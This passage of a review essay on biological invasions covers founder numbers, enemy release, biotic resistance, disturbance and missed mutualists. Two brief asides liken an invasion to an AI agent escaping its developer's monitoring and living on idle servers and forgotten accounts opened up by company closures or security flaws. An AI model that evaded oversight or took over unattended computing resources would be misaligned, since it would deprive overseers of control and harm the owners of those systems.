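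According to Cassey and colleagues, the number of individuals released in these experiments affected establishment most between 10 and 100. They conclude that managers would have to cut releases to single figures to be fairly confident of preventing establishment. However, this range does not apply to every introduction. The experimenters counted a population as established if it was still alive after a set period of more than one generation, a less demanding standard than those used for wild populations. Some species also need far more founders, as Duncan found with the dung beetle *Onitis alexis*.

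Across all the studies, the effect of propagule pressure was noticeably smaller in multivariate analyses, which include other predictors such as climate or species traits. Cassey and colleagues give two reasons. First, founder numbers may partly reflect some other cause of success. If people tend to release more individuals of fast-breeding species, an analysis of numbers alone will attribute some of the effect of fast breeding to numbers. Second, when predictors are correlated, some of the variation in success could be due to either, so adding one usually reduces the effect attributed to the other. A smaller effect in a multivariate analysis therefore isn't evidence that founder numbers don't matter.

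### The dispute over bird releases

Much of the historical evidence comes from birds. *Spatial Dynamics of Invasion* recounts that in 1996 Veltman and colleagues analysed 496 introductions of 79 bird species to New Zealand and found that repeated introduction was the strongest predictor of establishment. But people may keep releasing a bird because it is already doing well, in which case its success causes the repeated releases.

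Moulton and Cropper (2019) make this objection to the historical data in general in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*. The records often give only the total released over an unknown number of years. One entry lists 4,114,235 common pheasants. Managers also released game birds into already established populations to give hunters more to shoot.

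In a database of 832 bird introductions, Moulton and Cropper found that 28% of releases of 2 to 10 birds succeeded, compared with 34% of releases of 11 to 100, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also grouped the releases into 38 size classes and found no significant relationship between size and success. They suggest an "Anna Karenina" principle, in which an introduction must overcome every obstacle to succeed, so each failure can have its own cause. In earlier work on game birds in the continental United States, 13 of 17 species failed every time, but 10 of those 13 succeeded elsewhere.

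*The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, a reply published in *PeerJ* in 2020, re-analysed the same 832 introductions. It argued that releases of 2 to 10 birds are a poor test, because success is low throughout that range and any S-shaped curve is nearly flat there. It also found that Moulton and Cropper had miscalculated their confidence intervals. For the smallest size class, their interval ran from below zero to almost 100%, but the correct one was 23% to 34%. An analysis that accounted for the number of releases in each class found a highly significant positive relationship between the number of birds released and success, even with Moulton and Cropper's 38 classes.

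Moulton and Cropper's own figures also support this view when the larger releases are included. Of the 297 releases of more than 100 birds, 142 (48%) succeeded. They also ran a standard regression on the individual releases and found a significant positive slope, but gave it little weight because it mixed so many species, places and periods.

Accounting for the mixing they worried about strengthens the case for propagule pressure. In the re-analysis, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.4 when all the birds were lumped together, but by about 2.6 when the model allowed for differences between bird families and between locations. Game birds explain part of the change. People released them in large numbers, but they tend to fail more often than other birds, so lumping them in with the rest hid some of the effect of founder numbers.

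The reply addresses the complaint about repeated releases by citing earlier work in which founder numbers still predicted success among birds that people had released only once. Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher sets the numbers in advance.

Other critics have suggested that the whole effect comes from New Zealand, which accounts for 231 of the 832 introductions. Acclimatisation societies released many birds there, and several research groups analysed the same records. Cassey and colleagues tested this suggestion by grouping studies that shared data. The effect for New Zealand birds was larger than average, at 0.74, but its interval of 0.48 to 0.99 overlapped the overall interval. The effect also appeared elsewhere, so New Zealand can't be the whole explanation.

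The replies make a convincing case that founder numbers matter, but a much weaker one that they matter most. In the re-analysis, founder numbers explained about 12.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the full model, which also included bird family and location, explained 48%. Both sides cite a global study by Redding and colleagues (2019), and each can claim support from it, because propagule pressure explained more than any other single variable but the characteristics of a location, taken together, explained more still.

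### Numbers at an unsuitable site

A large release can partly make up for a poor site. *Synergistic Effects of Microenvironmental Heterogeneity and Propagule Pressure Drive the Adaptive Expansion*, a 2025 study of an invasive wetland plant in an arid region, found that propagule pressure was the strongest predictor of establishment. Sowing more seed partly compensated for dry soil on the middle and upper slopes, probably because some of the extra seeds landed in damper spots. The year of seed collection affected long-term survival but not establishment.

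*Herping the African Continent*, a recent review of alien reptiles and amphibians in sub-Saharan Africa, suggests that low numbers may be the main reason most animals that escape from terrariums fail to form populations. By 2011, the only alien reptile established in South Africa was the Brahminy blind snake, whose females reproduce without males. But it also reports that an unsuitable climate prevents establishment however many animals are released. For example, the green iguana could establish itself in western and central Africa, but not in the south.

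Some recent work uses "propagule pressure" to describe the offspring of an invasion already under way. *High Propagule Pressure and Patchy Biotic Resistance Control the Local Invasion Process* (2025) measured it in a forest in Uruguay by counting seedlings of an invasive tree, *Ligustrum lucidum*. There were about 254 per square metre, some 250 times as many as for the next most common species. Ricciardi and colleagues exclude such offspring from their definition. This is sensible, because a high seedling count shows that the trees are reproducing but doesn't show that many founders started the invasion.

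Releasing more founders doesn't reliably lead to more harm. Ricciardi and colleagues found no relationship between the number of hoofed mammals released in New Zealand and their ecological impact, although the most damaging species, the red deer, had received the greatest introduction effort. Introduced animals can also do harm without establishing a population. Repeatedly released domestic dogs and cats have interbred with wild canids and wildcats and eroded their genetic integrity, even where the wild animals outnumber them.

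## The view that missing enemies decide: enemy release

Predators, parasites and diseases hold a species back at home. Founders rarely bring all these enemies with them, and many are absent from the new region, so the species may multiply faster there. Keane and Crawley set out this idea for plants in 2002, in *Exotic plant invasions and the enemy release hypothesis*. They proposed that herbivores and other enemies control an introduced plant less, so it rapidly becomes more widespread and abundant. In the birth-death model, release lowers the death rate *d* and can also raise the birth rate *b*, since a plant that loses fewer leaves can produce more seeds.

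The hypothesis combines four claims:

- Enemies limit the species in its native range.
- The species leaves those enemies behind.
- Enemies in the new region don't replace them.
- The population grows faster as a result.

All four claims have to be true. A plant that insects barely affect at home gains little by losing them, and a plant that loses ten species of beetle but gains one voracious snail may be worse off. Blackburn and Ewen (2016), in *Parasites as Drivers and Passengers of Human-Mediated Biological Invasions*, add that researchers must also show that the escape decided the outcome, rather than something else such as a favourable climate. Most studies test only whether the species left its enemies behind, which is the easiest claim to check.

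Similarly, escaping a developer's monitoring would help an AI agent only if that monitoring had been shutting down many agents like it, and if cloud providers and network administrators did not shut it down just as quickly.

### Two kinds of comparison

Researchers usually test enemy release in one of two ways. Biogeographical studies compare a species in its native and introduced ranges, while community studies compare introduced species with the native species living alongside them. Meijer, Schilthuizen and colleagues (2016), in *A review and meta-analysis of the enemy release hypothesis*, explain the weaknesses of each. Two ranges can differ in many ways besides their enemies. Community studies compare species in the same surroundings, but some plants attract more insects than others wherever they grow. Comparing native and introduced plants of the same genus reduces that problem.

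The two designs also measure different things, so their results can disagree and both be correct. Suppose insects eat 20% of a plant's leaves at home and 10% in its new region, where they eat only 5% of its competitors' leaves. The plant suffers half as much damage as it did at home, but still twice as much as its competitors.

Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004), in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, found this kind of disagreement among 25 studies. Of the 12 that compared species in their native and introduced ranges, 11 supported enemy release at least in part. Of the 13 that compared newcomers with natives, four supported it, four found the opposite and five found no difference. This disagreement may be one reason Jeschke and colleagues found only mixed support for the hypothesis.

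Meijer and colleagues suspected that earlier reviews had mixed too many kinds of organism, so they looked only at plants and plant-eating insects. They collected 68 datasets covering more than 700 plant species.

| Measure | Newcomers and natives in one place | The same plants in two ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Number of insect species | Significantly higher on natives | Higher at home in all 11 datasets, but the pooled result was not significant |
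| Number of individual insects | No significant difference | Significantly higher at home |
| Leaf damage | No significant difference | Higher at home in all four datasets, each of a single plant species |

Introduced plants have fewer kinds of insect than their native neighbours, but it isn't clear that they have fewer insects overall or suffer less insect damage. Meijer and colleagues explain the shortage of insect species by specialisation, since most plant-eating insects can feed on only one genus or even one species of plant. An insect that switches to an introduced plant finds few competitors there and can become numerous. For example, the apple maggot fly moved from hawthorn to apple after people brought apple trees to North America about 400 years ago.

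The best test would combine both designs and study invasions in both directions, but Meijer and colleagues found very few studies that did. *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* comes close. It tested tansy, which is native to Europe and invasive in the United States, and Canada goldenrod, for which the reverse is true. If the United States simply had fewer harmful insects than Europe, tansy would seem to have escaped its enemies and goldenrod would seem to have gained some. The experiment covered insects and soil organisms, with and without competing plants, and all three factors in the title affected the result.

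### Counting the enemies left behind

The best-known evidence that newcomers lose their enemies comes from two papers that *Nature* published in 2003. *Introduced species and their missing parasites*, by Torchin, Lafferty and colleagues, examined 26 animal species, including molluscs, fish and mammals. According to innovations-report's *Researchers find invasive species are healthy species*, an average species had 16 kinds of parasite at home, brought fewer than three of them to a new region and picked up about four there, for a total of about seven, less than half the original number. Parasites also infected a smaller percentage of animals in introduced populations.

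In the other paper, Mitchell and Power compared the diseases of 473 plant species in their native range and in the United States, where people had introduced them. In the United States, the plants were infected by an average of 84% fewer species of fungus and 24% fewer viruses.

An introduced species can lose its enemies in several ways. A parasite that infects few hosts may by chance infect none of the founders, and infected founders may die on the journey. Zebra mussels can travel as drifting larvae, which may lack the parasites that adults carry. Many flukes need several host species to complete their life cycle, and one of those hosts may be absent from the new region. Parasites that arrive may still die out if their hosts are too thinly spread to infect one another.

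The counts probably exaggerate the loss, however. Researchers know much more about parasites in native ranges. When Torchin's team sampled 26 studies of parasites in rats, rabbits and mosquitofish, only five concerned introduced populations. Colautti and colleagues also object to comparing an introduced population with the whole native range. Suppose a species has 40 parasites across Europe, but only 15 of them occur near the port that the founders left from. The other 25 would be counted as lost, although the founders never had them. Founders are also more likely to lose rare parasites than common ones, which usually do the most harm.

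Nearly all newcomers lose enemies, whether or not they become invasive, so this loss can't by itself explain why only some of them do. Colautti and colleagues found no studies of enemy release in harmless newcomers.

### From missing enemies to faster growth

A missing enemy matters only if it did some harm, so some researchers measure damage directly. In *The great escape*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023) studied 16 European plant species that now also grow in Australia, using five sites in Europe and seven in Australia. One researcher made all 11,600 estimates of how much of a leaf herbivores had eaten or damaged, which avoided differences between observers. The plants had 6.55 times as much leaf damage in Europe as in Australia (95% confidence interval about 3 to 14). All 16 species had more damage in Europe, and the difference was statistically significant for half of them.

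The size of the difference was unrelated to temperature, rainfall, humidity, elevation, how long ago a species had reached Australia or how much of the country it occupied. The lack of a link with area is a problem for enemy release, since plants that escaped more damage should have spread further. With 16 species the study could easily have missed a modest effect, although it did find that earlier arrivals occupied more area. The database Weeds Australia lists only six of the 16 as invasive, so a large drop in leaf damage was evidently not enough to make the other ten invade. *In poor taste*, a later paper by the same team (Xirocostas, Slavich and colleagues), reports no correlation between how tasty a plant's leaves are and how strong its release is.

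*How strong is enemy release?* (Zeng, Schembri and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest compilation, with 691 comparisons covering plants, animals and algae on land and in water. On average, species faced 30% as much pressure from enemies in their introduced range as at home, and 57% as much as native relatives in the same place. But in 36% of comparisons, the introduced population faced more pressure.

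The effect was strong when researchers had counted kinds of enemy and weaker when they had measured damage. For measures of fitness, such as survival or reproduction, it was not statistically significant. Newcomers might still benefit, since fitness varies for many reasons and a real gain could be hard to detect. Still, the evidence for enemy release is weakest for fitness, which matters most to an invasion.

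Newcomers may also fail to benefit from escaping their enemies because they leave helpful species behind, such as pollinators. Scimex's *Missing home* reports a review in which helpful interactions occurred 2.3 times as often in the home range as in the introduced range.

Experiments that remove the enemies can test the effect on growth directly. Colautti and colleagues found four that did so in comparisons between ranges:

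- European beachgrass had fewer harmful soil worms in its introduced range, but sterilising the soil didn't improve germination, survival or growth.
- Pesticide and fungicide treatments had a significant effect on the tropical shrub *Clidemia hirta* in the forest understorey but not in the open.
- Organisms in the soil harmed black cherry seedlings in their native range but not in the introduced range.
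- Spotted knapweed benefited more from sterilised soil at home than abroad, but the effect on its weight varied among populations from a 24% loss to a 900% gain.

Even the two experiments with results clearly favourable to enemy release, on black cherry and knapweed, are hard to interpret, because sterilising soil kills helpful microbes as well as harmful ones. The black cherry seedlings also grew more than twice as well in foreign soil whether or not the researchers had sterilised it, so something other than missing enemies was helping them.

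Land plants may be poor subjects for testing enemy release, because enemies have particularly weak effects on them in their native ranges. Enemies affect marine organisms and freshwater plants much more strongly. Yet most experiments that compare native and introduced ranges use land plants, so researchers have tested the hypothesis most directly where it is least likely to hold. The stronger release that Zeng and colleagues found in fish and molluscs fits this explanation, but the weak release they found in algae does not.

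Some land plants depend on escaping their enemies. When researchers removed a grass's enemies in its native range, the grass produced more shoots and seeds. Its populations also grew more slowly in the native range than in the invaded one. Total leaf damage was similar in both ranges, so a survey of leaves alone would not have shown the difference.

### Trading defence for growth

A species might also benefit from losing enemies that did it little harm. Plants often defend themselves with toxins or tough leaves, which take resources that could go into growth. Without the enemies, plants no longer need these defences. Blossey and Nötzold proposed in 1995 that introduced plants therefore evolve to put fewer resources into defence and more into growth and reproduction. They called this the evolution of increased competitive ability.

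Researchers can test the idea by growing seeds from the native and introduced ranges in the same garden. If the idea is right, plants from the introduced range should grow larger than the others when protected from enemies and suffer more when herbivores from the native range attack them. Colautti and colleagues and *When the novelty wears off* (Dickie, Allen and Waller, 2025) both report mixed results. One difficulty is that a plant might divide the resources it no longer uses for defense among height, seed number and survival, leaving each improvement too small to detect.

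The benefit depends on the defences using resources that could otherwise go to growth or reproduction. It also disappears if new enemies provoke the same defences as the old ones. Evolution takes generations, so it can't help the founders survive, although it could help an established population become more abundant.

### How enemies catch up

Release can wear off as local enemies learn or evolve to attack the newcomer and as its old enemies arrive. Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues examined 124 European plant species in North America in *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges*. Species introduced 400 years ago had six times as many fungi and viruses as those introduced 40 years ago. Kelly (2009) notes that introduced animals also tend to pick up parasites from local animals, mostly parasites that can live on many hosts.

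Schulte, Wahl and Staude (2025), in *Non‐Native Plants Attain Native Levels of Microherbivory Richness With Time*, studied the same process in Europe using a database of 127,000 recorded interactions between plants and small organisms that live in or on them, such as leaf miners, mites and disease-causing fungi. Native plants hosted more than twice as many of these species as non-native plants. Among non-native plants, those that had arrived earlier or spread more widely hosted more. Woody plants reached the native average about 180 years after introduction, and other plants after about 306 years.

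The new enemies were mostly generalists. Enemies of widespread non-native plants used, on average, about twice as many host species as enemies of native plants. So a plant can end up with as many enemies as it had at home, but without the specialists.

Another estimate of how long release lasts is much shorter. Xirocostas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hawkes (2007), in which release was strongest in plants introduced less than 50 years earlier. Plants introduced 50 to 200 years earlier suffered about as much herbivory as they did at home. Both estimates could be right. A few generalist insects can eat as much as many specialists, so damage may return to its old level well before the number of enemy species does.

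Present-day surveys are therefore hard to interpret. Schulte and colleagues found the most enemies on the most widespread newcomers, which seems to contradict enemy release. But those plants may have spread while they had few enemies and collected more afterwards. Schulte and colleagues acknowledge that they can't settle this with their data, partly because a widespread plant isn't necessarily invasive.

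In *Non-Native, Non-Naturalised Plants Suffer Less Herbivory Than Native Plants* (2024), Ivison, van Kleunen and colleagues surveyed 2,752 species in 15 European botanical gardens. Non-native plants that had never established in the surrounding country had clearly less chewing damage than native plants, while those that had established were eaten about as much as natives. If low damage helped plants establish, the established species should have the least. However, herbivores have had more chance to adapt to plants that are common in the countryside, and many garden plants have never escaped, so they don't count as failed introductions.

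Some plants may succeed without lasting enemy release. In *No release for the wicked*, Schultheis, Berardi and Lau (2015) used three years of data on 61 plant species and found that release changed over time and was not associated with invasiveness. *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities* describes plants that became dominant despite the herbivores they attracted. Dickie and colleagues attribute this to rapid growth. In the birth-death model, such a plant has a high *b* that makes up for a high *d*.

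Dickie and colleagues argue that such a plant's enemies can even help it by attacking its neighbours. They illustrate this with a model of two plants that share an enemy but don't compete for space or food. At first, a slow-growing native plant coexists with the enemy. Then a fast-growing invader arrives and feeds a much larger enemy population. The invader replaces its losses quickly, but the native plant can't, and its numbers collapse. Ecologists call this apparent competition because it looks as if the invader had displaced the native plant directly.

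### Putting an enemy back

Biocontrol comes close to reversing enemy release. If a species became abundant because it had lost its enemies, then introducing one should make it less abundant. Many biocontrol agents fail to control their hosts, but those that succeed can have large effects. Xirocostas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Stiling and Cornelissen in which agents reduced the weight and reproductive output of weeds by more than 80%.

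The biological control of Australia's rabbits is a famous success. In 1950 government scientists released the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. A second virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, began to spread through the country in 1995. Pedler and colleagues (2016) linked rabbit biocontrol to the recovery of threatened desert mammals across a large area.

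But the myxoma virus comes from South American rabbits of a different genus, and the European rabbits in Australia had no evolutionary history with it. Its success is good evidence that an enemy can drastically reduce an invader, but not that rabbits overran Australia because they had left this enemy behind.

Biologists tried to control spotted knapweed by introducing two species of gall fly whose larvae live in the plant's flower heads. Deer mice ate the larvae, which made up as much as 86% of their diet, and too few larvae survived to control the knapweed. The mice also swallowed knapweed seeds and carried them to new places. Researchers later found living seeds in the droppings of great horned owls that had apparently eaten the mice, so the seeds could travel even farther.

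The knapweed case doesn't refute enemy release, because the flies might have been effective at home, where no deer mice ate them. A successful agent can also wrongly seem to support enemy release because, as Colautti and colleagues point out, biocontrol agents are newcomers too and may have escaped enemies of their own. If so, they could do more damage in the new region than at home. To test enemy release properly, researchers would have to show that the agent limits the plant in both ranges.

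### The conflict with founder numbers

Large releases succeed more often than small ones, as the review by Cassey and colleagues found. If missing parasites decided the outcome, small releases should have the advantage, because they are more likely to leave a parasite behind. If a parasite infects 5% of the source population, the chance that none of *N* founders carries it is 0.95^*N*, which is 60% for ten founders but only 0.6% for a hundred. Blackburn and Ewen say Drake pointed out this conflict in 2003. They conclude that escape from parasites is unlikely to be a primary cause of success, because its benefit seems to be outweighed by the protection that larger numbers give against bad luck.

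The birth-death model helps to show when this would be true. Let *b* be 1.1, and let *d* be 0.9 in a population without the parasite. Assume that one infected founder is enough to infect the whole population. A mild parasite then raises *d* to 1.0, and a severe one raises it to 1.2. For the mild parasite, the chance of establishment is

**0.95^*N* × [1 − (0.9/1.1)^*N*] + (1 − 0.95^*N*) × [1 − (1.0/1.1)^*N*]**

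The first half of the sum covers releases without the parasite, and the second half covers those with it. For the severe parasite, the second half is zero because deaths exceed births.

| Founders | Chance that none is infected | Establishment with a mild parasite | Establishment with a severe parasite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 18% | 17% |
| 10 | 60% | 76% | 52% |
| 100 | 0.6% | over 99.9% | 0.6% |

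If the parasite is mild, having more founders helps a population establish more than being free of the parasite does. A hundred infected founders are almost certain to establish a population, while ten uninfected founders have an 87% chance. If the parasite is severe, the ten uninfected founders do far better than the hundred infected ones. Real releases look more like the mild case, so parasites severe enough to reverse the pattern are probably uncommon among released founders.

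Blackburn and Ewen suggest one reason is that hosts with very harmful parasites may die on the journey, so those parasites seldom arrive, whether the release is large or small. The surviving hosts would then benefit from escaping these parasites, possibly a great deal. But successful and failed introductions would benefit alike, so comparing them would not reveal the benefit.

Some newcomers may even do better because they bring parasites. Grey squirrels brought a virus from North America to Britain that does them little harm but kills red squirrels quickly. Grey squirrels are also better competitors, but in some areas the red squirrels disappeared before the grey ones arrived, which suggests that the virus was helping the invasion. The disease was first identified more than 60 years before anyone suggested that it had a role in the red squirrel's decline. A larger release is more likely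 to bring such a parasite, so parasites could contribute to the success of large releases.

### Establishment or later abundance

Researchers can't yet test directly whether enemy release helps species establish because, according to Blackburn and Ewen, nobody has data on the parasites of failed introductions to compare with those of successful ones. Large introductions succeed more often, which is indirect evidence that enemy release isn't the main cause of establishment. It could still matter among introductions of the same size. There, a species that parasites hold down strongly at home should establish more often than one they barely affect, because it has more to gain from losing them.

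An effect on later abundance is more plausible, and Colautti and colleagues apply the hypothesis only to newcomers that have already established. Drake suggested that enemy release might also affect how far a population spreads. But Blackburn and Ewen knew of only two studies that had compared enemy release with the extent of spread, and these disagreed. Mitchell and Power found that plants that had lost more of their diseases were more widely invasive, but the result depended on a single unusual species. Van Kleunen and Fischer found that North American plants that had lost more of their fungal diseases had spread less widely in Europe. Blackburn and Ewen also doubt Drake's suggestion because introducing more individuals leads to wider spread as well as more frequent establishment.

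I think enemy release probably helps some species become abundant, especially those that enemies strongly limited at home, and mostly in the first decades after introduction. The evidence doesn't support it as a general explanation of why a few newcomers take over. Deliberate introductions could provide better evidence about establishment if biologists checked the founders for parasites before releasing them, then compared the populations that survived with those that died out.

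## The view that the receiving community decides

A newcomer gains little from losing its old enemies if resident species eat it, infect it or use up what it needs. Biotic resistance means that the competitors and enemies already present reduce a newcomer's success. The ecologist Elton (1958) argued in *The Reasons for Conservation*, a chapter of his book on invasions, that communities with many species are more stable than simple ones and better at keeping newcomers out.

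Elton gave six reasons, and *Foreword to Chapter Eight* (Simberloff and Ricciardi, 2020) reviews each of them. In mathematical models of one predator and one prey, the populations fluctuate wildly. In laboratory versions, it is hard to keep both species alive. Invaders had devastated many islands but few continents. Invasions and pest outbreaks were most frequent on farmland, where people often grow a single imported crop and kill much of what lives around it. Tropical forests, which have very many species, seemed to have few outbreaks. Finally, Canadian orchards sprayed with DDT developed new pests because the spray had killed the pests' natural enemies, while unsprayed orchards had few pests.

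Only the islands and the farmland bear much on invasions, and neither is clear evidence that diversity keeps invaders out. *Elton revisited* (Levine and D'Antonio, 1999) points out that Elton did not separate a newcomer's chance of establishing itself from the harm it does afterwards. Island species often suffer more from invaders than continental species do, but there was too little data to tell whether intact island communities are easier to enter. Farmland has few species, but farmers also plough, spray and fertilise it, and any of these could let newcomers in.

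Elton himself gave up the claim about tropical forests. As more data came in, he decided that outbreaks had been scarce there only because so much of the forest was undisturbed. Several later authors give the same explanation for the small number of invasions there, and add that few non-native species have arrived.

### How residents could keep a newcomer out

A community with more species usually uses more of the available light, water and food, which leaves less for a newcomer. It is also more likely to include a particularly strong competitor, or a predator that eats almost anything. Perkins, Leger and Nowak (2011), in *Invasion triangle*, note that one effective enemy may be enough. If so, having more species matters mainly because it makes the right one more likely to be there.

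Mathematical models consistently support Elton. In a typical one, researchers draw the strength of the interactions between species at random, discard the unstable communities, and add one new species to each of the rest. Levine and D'Antonio report that the newcomer succeeds less often when there are more resident species. The ecologist Case found that even newcomers that competed as well as the residents often failed in diverse communities, because the residents were there first and in greater numbers.

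A model with one resident species and one newcomer shows how a head start can decide the outcome. Suppose the habitat can support 1,000 individuals of either species, and each individual takes up 20% more room from the other species' point of view than from its own. With *N* newcomers and *R* residents, the newcomers' growth rate per individual is

***r* × [1 − (*N* + 1.2*R*)/1,000]**

and the residents' is the same with *N* and *R* exchanged. If there are 1,000 residents, the bracket is negative and the newcomers decline. A higher *r* doesn't help, since it only makes them decline faster. Because the two species are otherwise identical, the one that starts with more individuals wins, and the newcomers would need more than 1,000 founders to displace the residents.

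People who restore damaged land can use this effect by giving native plants a head start. *Meta-analysis identifies native priority as a mechanism* pools experiments with sown seed and reports that a head start can reduce the performance of invasive plants by more than half.

Resistance can also depend on a community's history. Law and Morton built model communities by adding species one at a time from pools of different sizes. Communities built from larger pools were harder to invade, even though all the communities settled at about five species. They had already faced more kinds of newcomer, and only the combinations that withstood them remained.

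The models draw the newcomer's interactions from the same range as the residents', so they leave out newcomers that are radically different. Levine and D'Antonio expect diversity to matter little when an invader uses different resources from the natives or competes much better than they do, and some of the most damaging invaders are of this kind.

### Small plots and whole regions

Field studies often contradict the models. Levine and D'Antonio's review found that in most studies comparing natural communities, those with more native species also had more invaders. Experiments that added seeds or animals to natural communities also tended to find the diverse ones easier to invade. When researchers assembled the communities themselves, diversity sometimes helped newcomers and sometimes hindered them.

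The size of the areas compared explains part of the disagreement. *Resolving the invasion paradox*, a review of plant studies, reports that places with more native species tend to have fewer alien species when researchers compare small plots, and more when they compare large ones. The total area a study covers has a similar effect.

Both relationships can exist in the same landscape. Suppose that on poor soil, a plot with four native species has three alien species and a plot with six natives has two. On rich soil, a plot with ten natives has seven aliens and a plot with twelve has six. On each soil, the plot with two more native species has one fewer alien species, as Elton would expect. But the rich soil averages 11 native and 6.5 alien species per plot, and the poor soil only 5 and 2.5. A researcher who compared the two soils would conclude that diversity attracts invaders, when in fact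 the rich soil suits native and alien plants alike.

Plants compete with their neighbours, so small plots are the right place to look for competition. A large region contains many soils and climates, and plants at opposite ends of it never compete. This may be one reason only 29% of the tests in the review by Jeschke and colleagues supported biotic resistance.

Small plots can be misleading too. A plot may have few native species because an invader has already driven the others out. Along rivers, the places with the most native species can also be those where the water delivers the most seeds, including alien ones. Experiments avoid both problems, but most cover small areas. The evidence that diversity itself keeps newcomers out is therefore best at the scale of a few square metres, and there is little reason to think that a country with many native species is safer than one with few.

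### Disturbance and unused resources

Davis, Grime and Thompson (2000), in *Fluctuating resources in plant communities*, propose that a plant community is easier to invade when its resident plants leave more light, water and nutrients unused. The unused amount can increase because the supply rises, as in a wet year or after fertiliser runs off a field, or because the residents take up less, as after a fire, heavy grazing or an outbreak of disease.

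If the supply of a resource is 100 units and the residents use 95, a newcomer has to live on 5. A wet year that raises the supply to 120 leaves 25 units, and a fire that cuts the residents' use to 70 leaves 30. If both happen, 50 units are free, ten times the original amount. An experiment by Burke and Grime in a British limestone grassland fits this account. Invasion was greatest where they had added nutrients, and particularly rapid where they had also disturbed the ground.

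The theory also explains why drought sometimes hinders invasion and sometimes helps it. A drought leaves less spare water, so fewer newcomers get in. But a drought severe enough to kill the residents leaves gaps, and once the rain returns, the same place can be easier to invade than before. Davis and colleagues therefore treat openness to invasion as something that changes from year to year, or even within a year. They predict that it is not necessarily linked to diversity, since a community with many species can leave resources unused after a fire, and one with few species can use nearly everything in a stable environment.

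For an escaped AI agent, idle servers and forgotten accounts that still work would be unused resources. Their number could jump after a company closes or a widely used program turns out to have a security flaw.

An opening only helps newcomers that arrive while it lasts, and the community may still eliminate them later. Suppose a fire kills 900 of the 1,000 residents in the two-species model above. The newcomers then need just over 100 founders to win, instead of just over 1,000. If only 50 arrive, they multiply about fivefold in the open space, but the residents recover faster, and the newcomers decline and disappear once space runs short.

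Invasions also happen without disturbance. Elton's own field site, Wytham Woods near Oxford, had gained grey squirrels and European sycamores although it was more or less pristine. Unused resources are also available to native plants as well as to newcomers. Davis and colleagues accept this, and cite a comparison in which invading plants and native colonisers had much the same traits. The theory therefore explains when a place is open to invasion, but not why an alien species should benefit more than a native one. *The fluctuating resource hypothesis explains invasibility, but not exotic advantage following disturbance*, a later test of the theory, reports the same limit.

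### Predators and prey that have never met

The enemy release hypothesis assumes that a newcomer benefits from having no shared history with the local predators. The newcomer could equally be harmed, because it may not recognise those predators or know how to escape them. Biologists call this prey naïveté.

Narimanov, Hatamli and Entling (2021), in *Prey naïveté rather than enemy release*, tested the two possibilities with *Mermessus trilobatus*, a tiny North American spider that is invasive in Europe. They let 101 of the invaders and 101 spiders of a similar native species each build a web alone in a glass jar, then added a hungry European spider that hunts on the ground and checked the jar daily for three days. The predators ate 70 of the invaders and 25 of the natives. The natives usually hid in the densest part of their webs, where the predators couldn't reach them. The invaders often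 fled their webs, and the predators caught them easily.

The spider has spread more than 1,000 kilometres since biologists first recorded it near Karlsruhe in the late 1970s, although this evidence suggests it should be struggling. Earlier laboratory experiments also found it a weaker competitor than native spiders of the same family, and it doesn't benefit from disturbed soil. Narimanov and colleagues suggest that it may reproduce fast enough to make up for its losses, as some heavily eaten invasive plants do. They also can't rule out that it has escaped parasites or diseases. Losses could be lower in a meadow than in a small jar, where a fleeing spider has nowhere to go.

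The predators can be naïve too. In Tahiti, local predators die of poisoning when they eat the glassy-winged sharpshooter, an invasive insect that does not harm predators in its native range in this way. Alcoverro, Arthur and Cebrian argue that native animals may also be wary of eating a newcomer at first, which lets it proliferate, and that resistance can grow as they become familiar with it. They studied how resistance to a highly invasive alga develops, comparing different places instead of following one place over time.

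How long the predators have lived alongside the invader therefore matters in any test. The predators in the German experiment came from meadows less than 50 kilometres from where the invasion probably began, so they had had about 45 years to get used to the new prey. Predators from a region that *Mermessus trilobatus* has not reached might have eaten fewer of them. Narimanov and colleagues propose testing this, which would help to distinguish the effect of naïve prey from the effect of learning by predators.

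### Partners left behind

A species that escapes its enemies by moving to a new place also loses its helpers. Many plants need insects to carry their pollen, animals to spread their seeds, or microbes to help their roots take up nutrients. Biologists call such partners mutualists, and the missed mutualist hypothesis holds that newcomers do worse without them. It has received far less attention than enemy release. *Advancing the missed mutualist hypothesis* (Moles, Dalrymple and colleagues, 2022) reports a May 2022 search that found 1,084 papers that used the phrase "enemy release" and three that mentioned missed mutualists.

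They then compared plants in their native and introduced ranges, using only studies that had measured both in the same way. The plants had 1.9 times as many partner species in their native range as in the new one. That figure comes from only eight plant species, and the 2.3-fold difference in how often helpful interactions occur comes from nine. Seven species in each group followed the pattern, so the direction of the differences is more certain than their size.

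Species differ widely. Seed-dispersing animals visited the silver wattle, *Acacia dealbata*, 8.6 times as often in its native Australia as in Portugal. The thorn apple, *Datura stramonium*, had 25% fewer pollinator species in its native range than where it was introduced, but they visited it three times as often. Counting partner species can therefore lead to a different conclusion from counting visits, as can happen in studies of enemy release when some count insect species and others measure leaf damage.

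In the birth-death model, a missing partner usually lowers *b*, which can cancel the benefit of missing enemies. Suppose a plant has *b* = 1.1 and *d* = 1.0 at home. If leaving its enemies behind lowers *d* to 0.8, but losing its pollinators lowers *b* to 0.7, the plant can't replace itself and fails even without its enemies.

It is much harder to show that this has happened. A comparison of two ranges can include only species that established themselves in both, so the meta-analysis leaves out every plant that failed to establish itself in a new range. The lodgepole pine, *Pinus contorta*, is highly invasive even though its seedlings gained twice as much weight with microbes from soil in its native range as with microbes from its introduced range. Moles and colleagues come closest to a case of failure with grasses of the genus *Poa*, which pass a helpful fungus from parent to seed. Losing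 the fungus can make it harder for the grass to establish itself in a new range.

Governments in Australia and the United States already act on this idea. They rate a plant that depends on a specialist pollinator as a lower risk if its pollinator isn't introduced with it. But that rating can go out of date, because a plant that is harmless today could start to spread once a suitable pollinator arrives. Many plants introduced to Europe rely on bumblebees that people also introduced.

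### What can follow arrival

A newcomer's first years show its birth and death rates under conditions that may not last. The residents may still be recovering from a fire, predators may not yet have learned to eat the newcomer, and inbreeding may not yet have begun to harm it. The newcomer may therefore do much better or much worse later.

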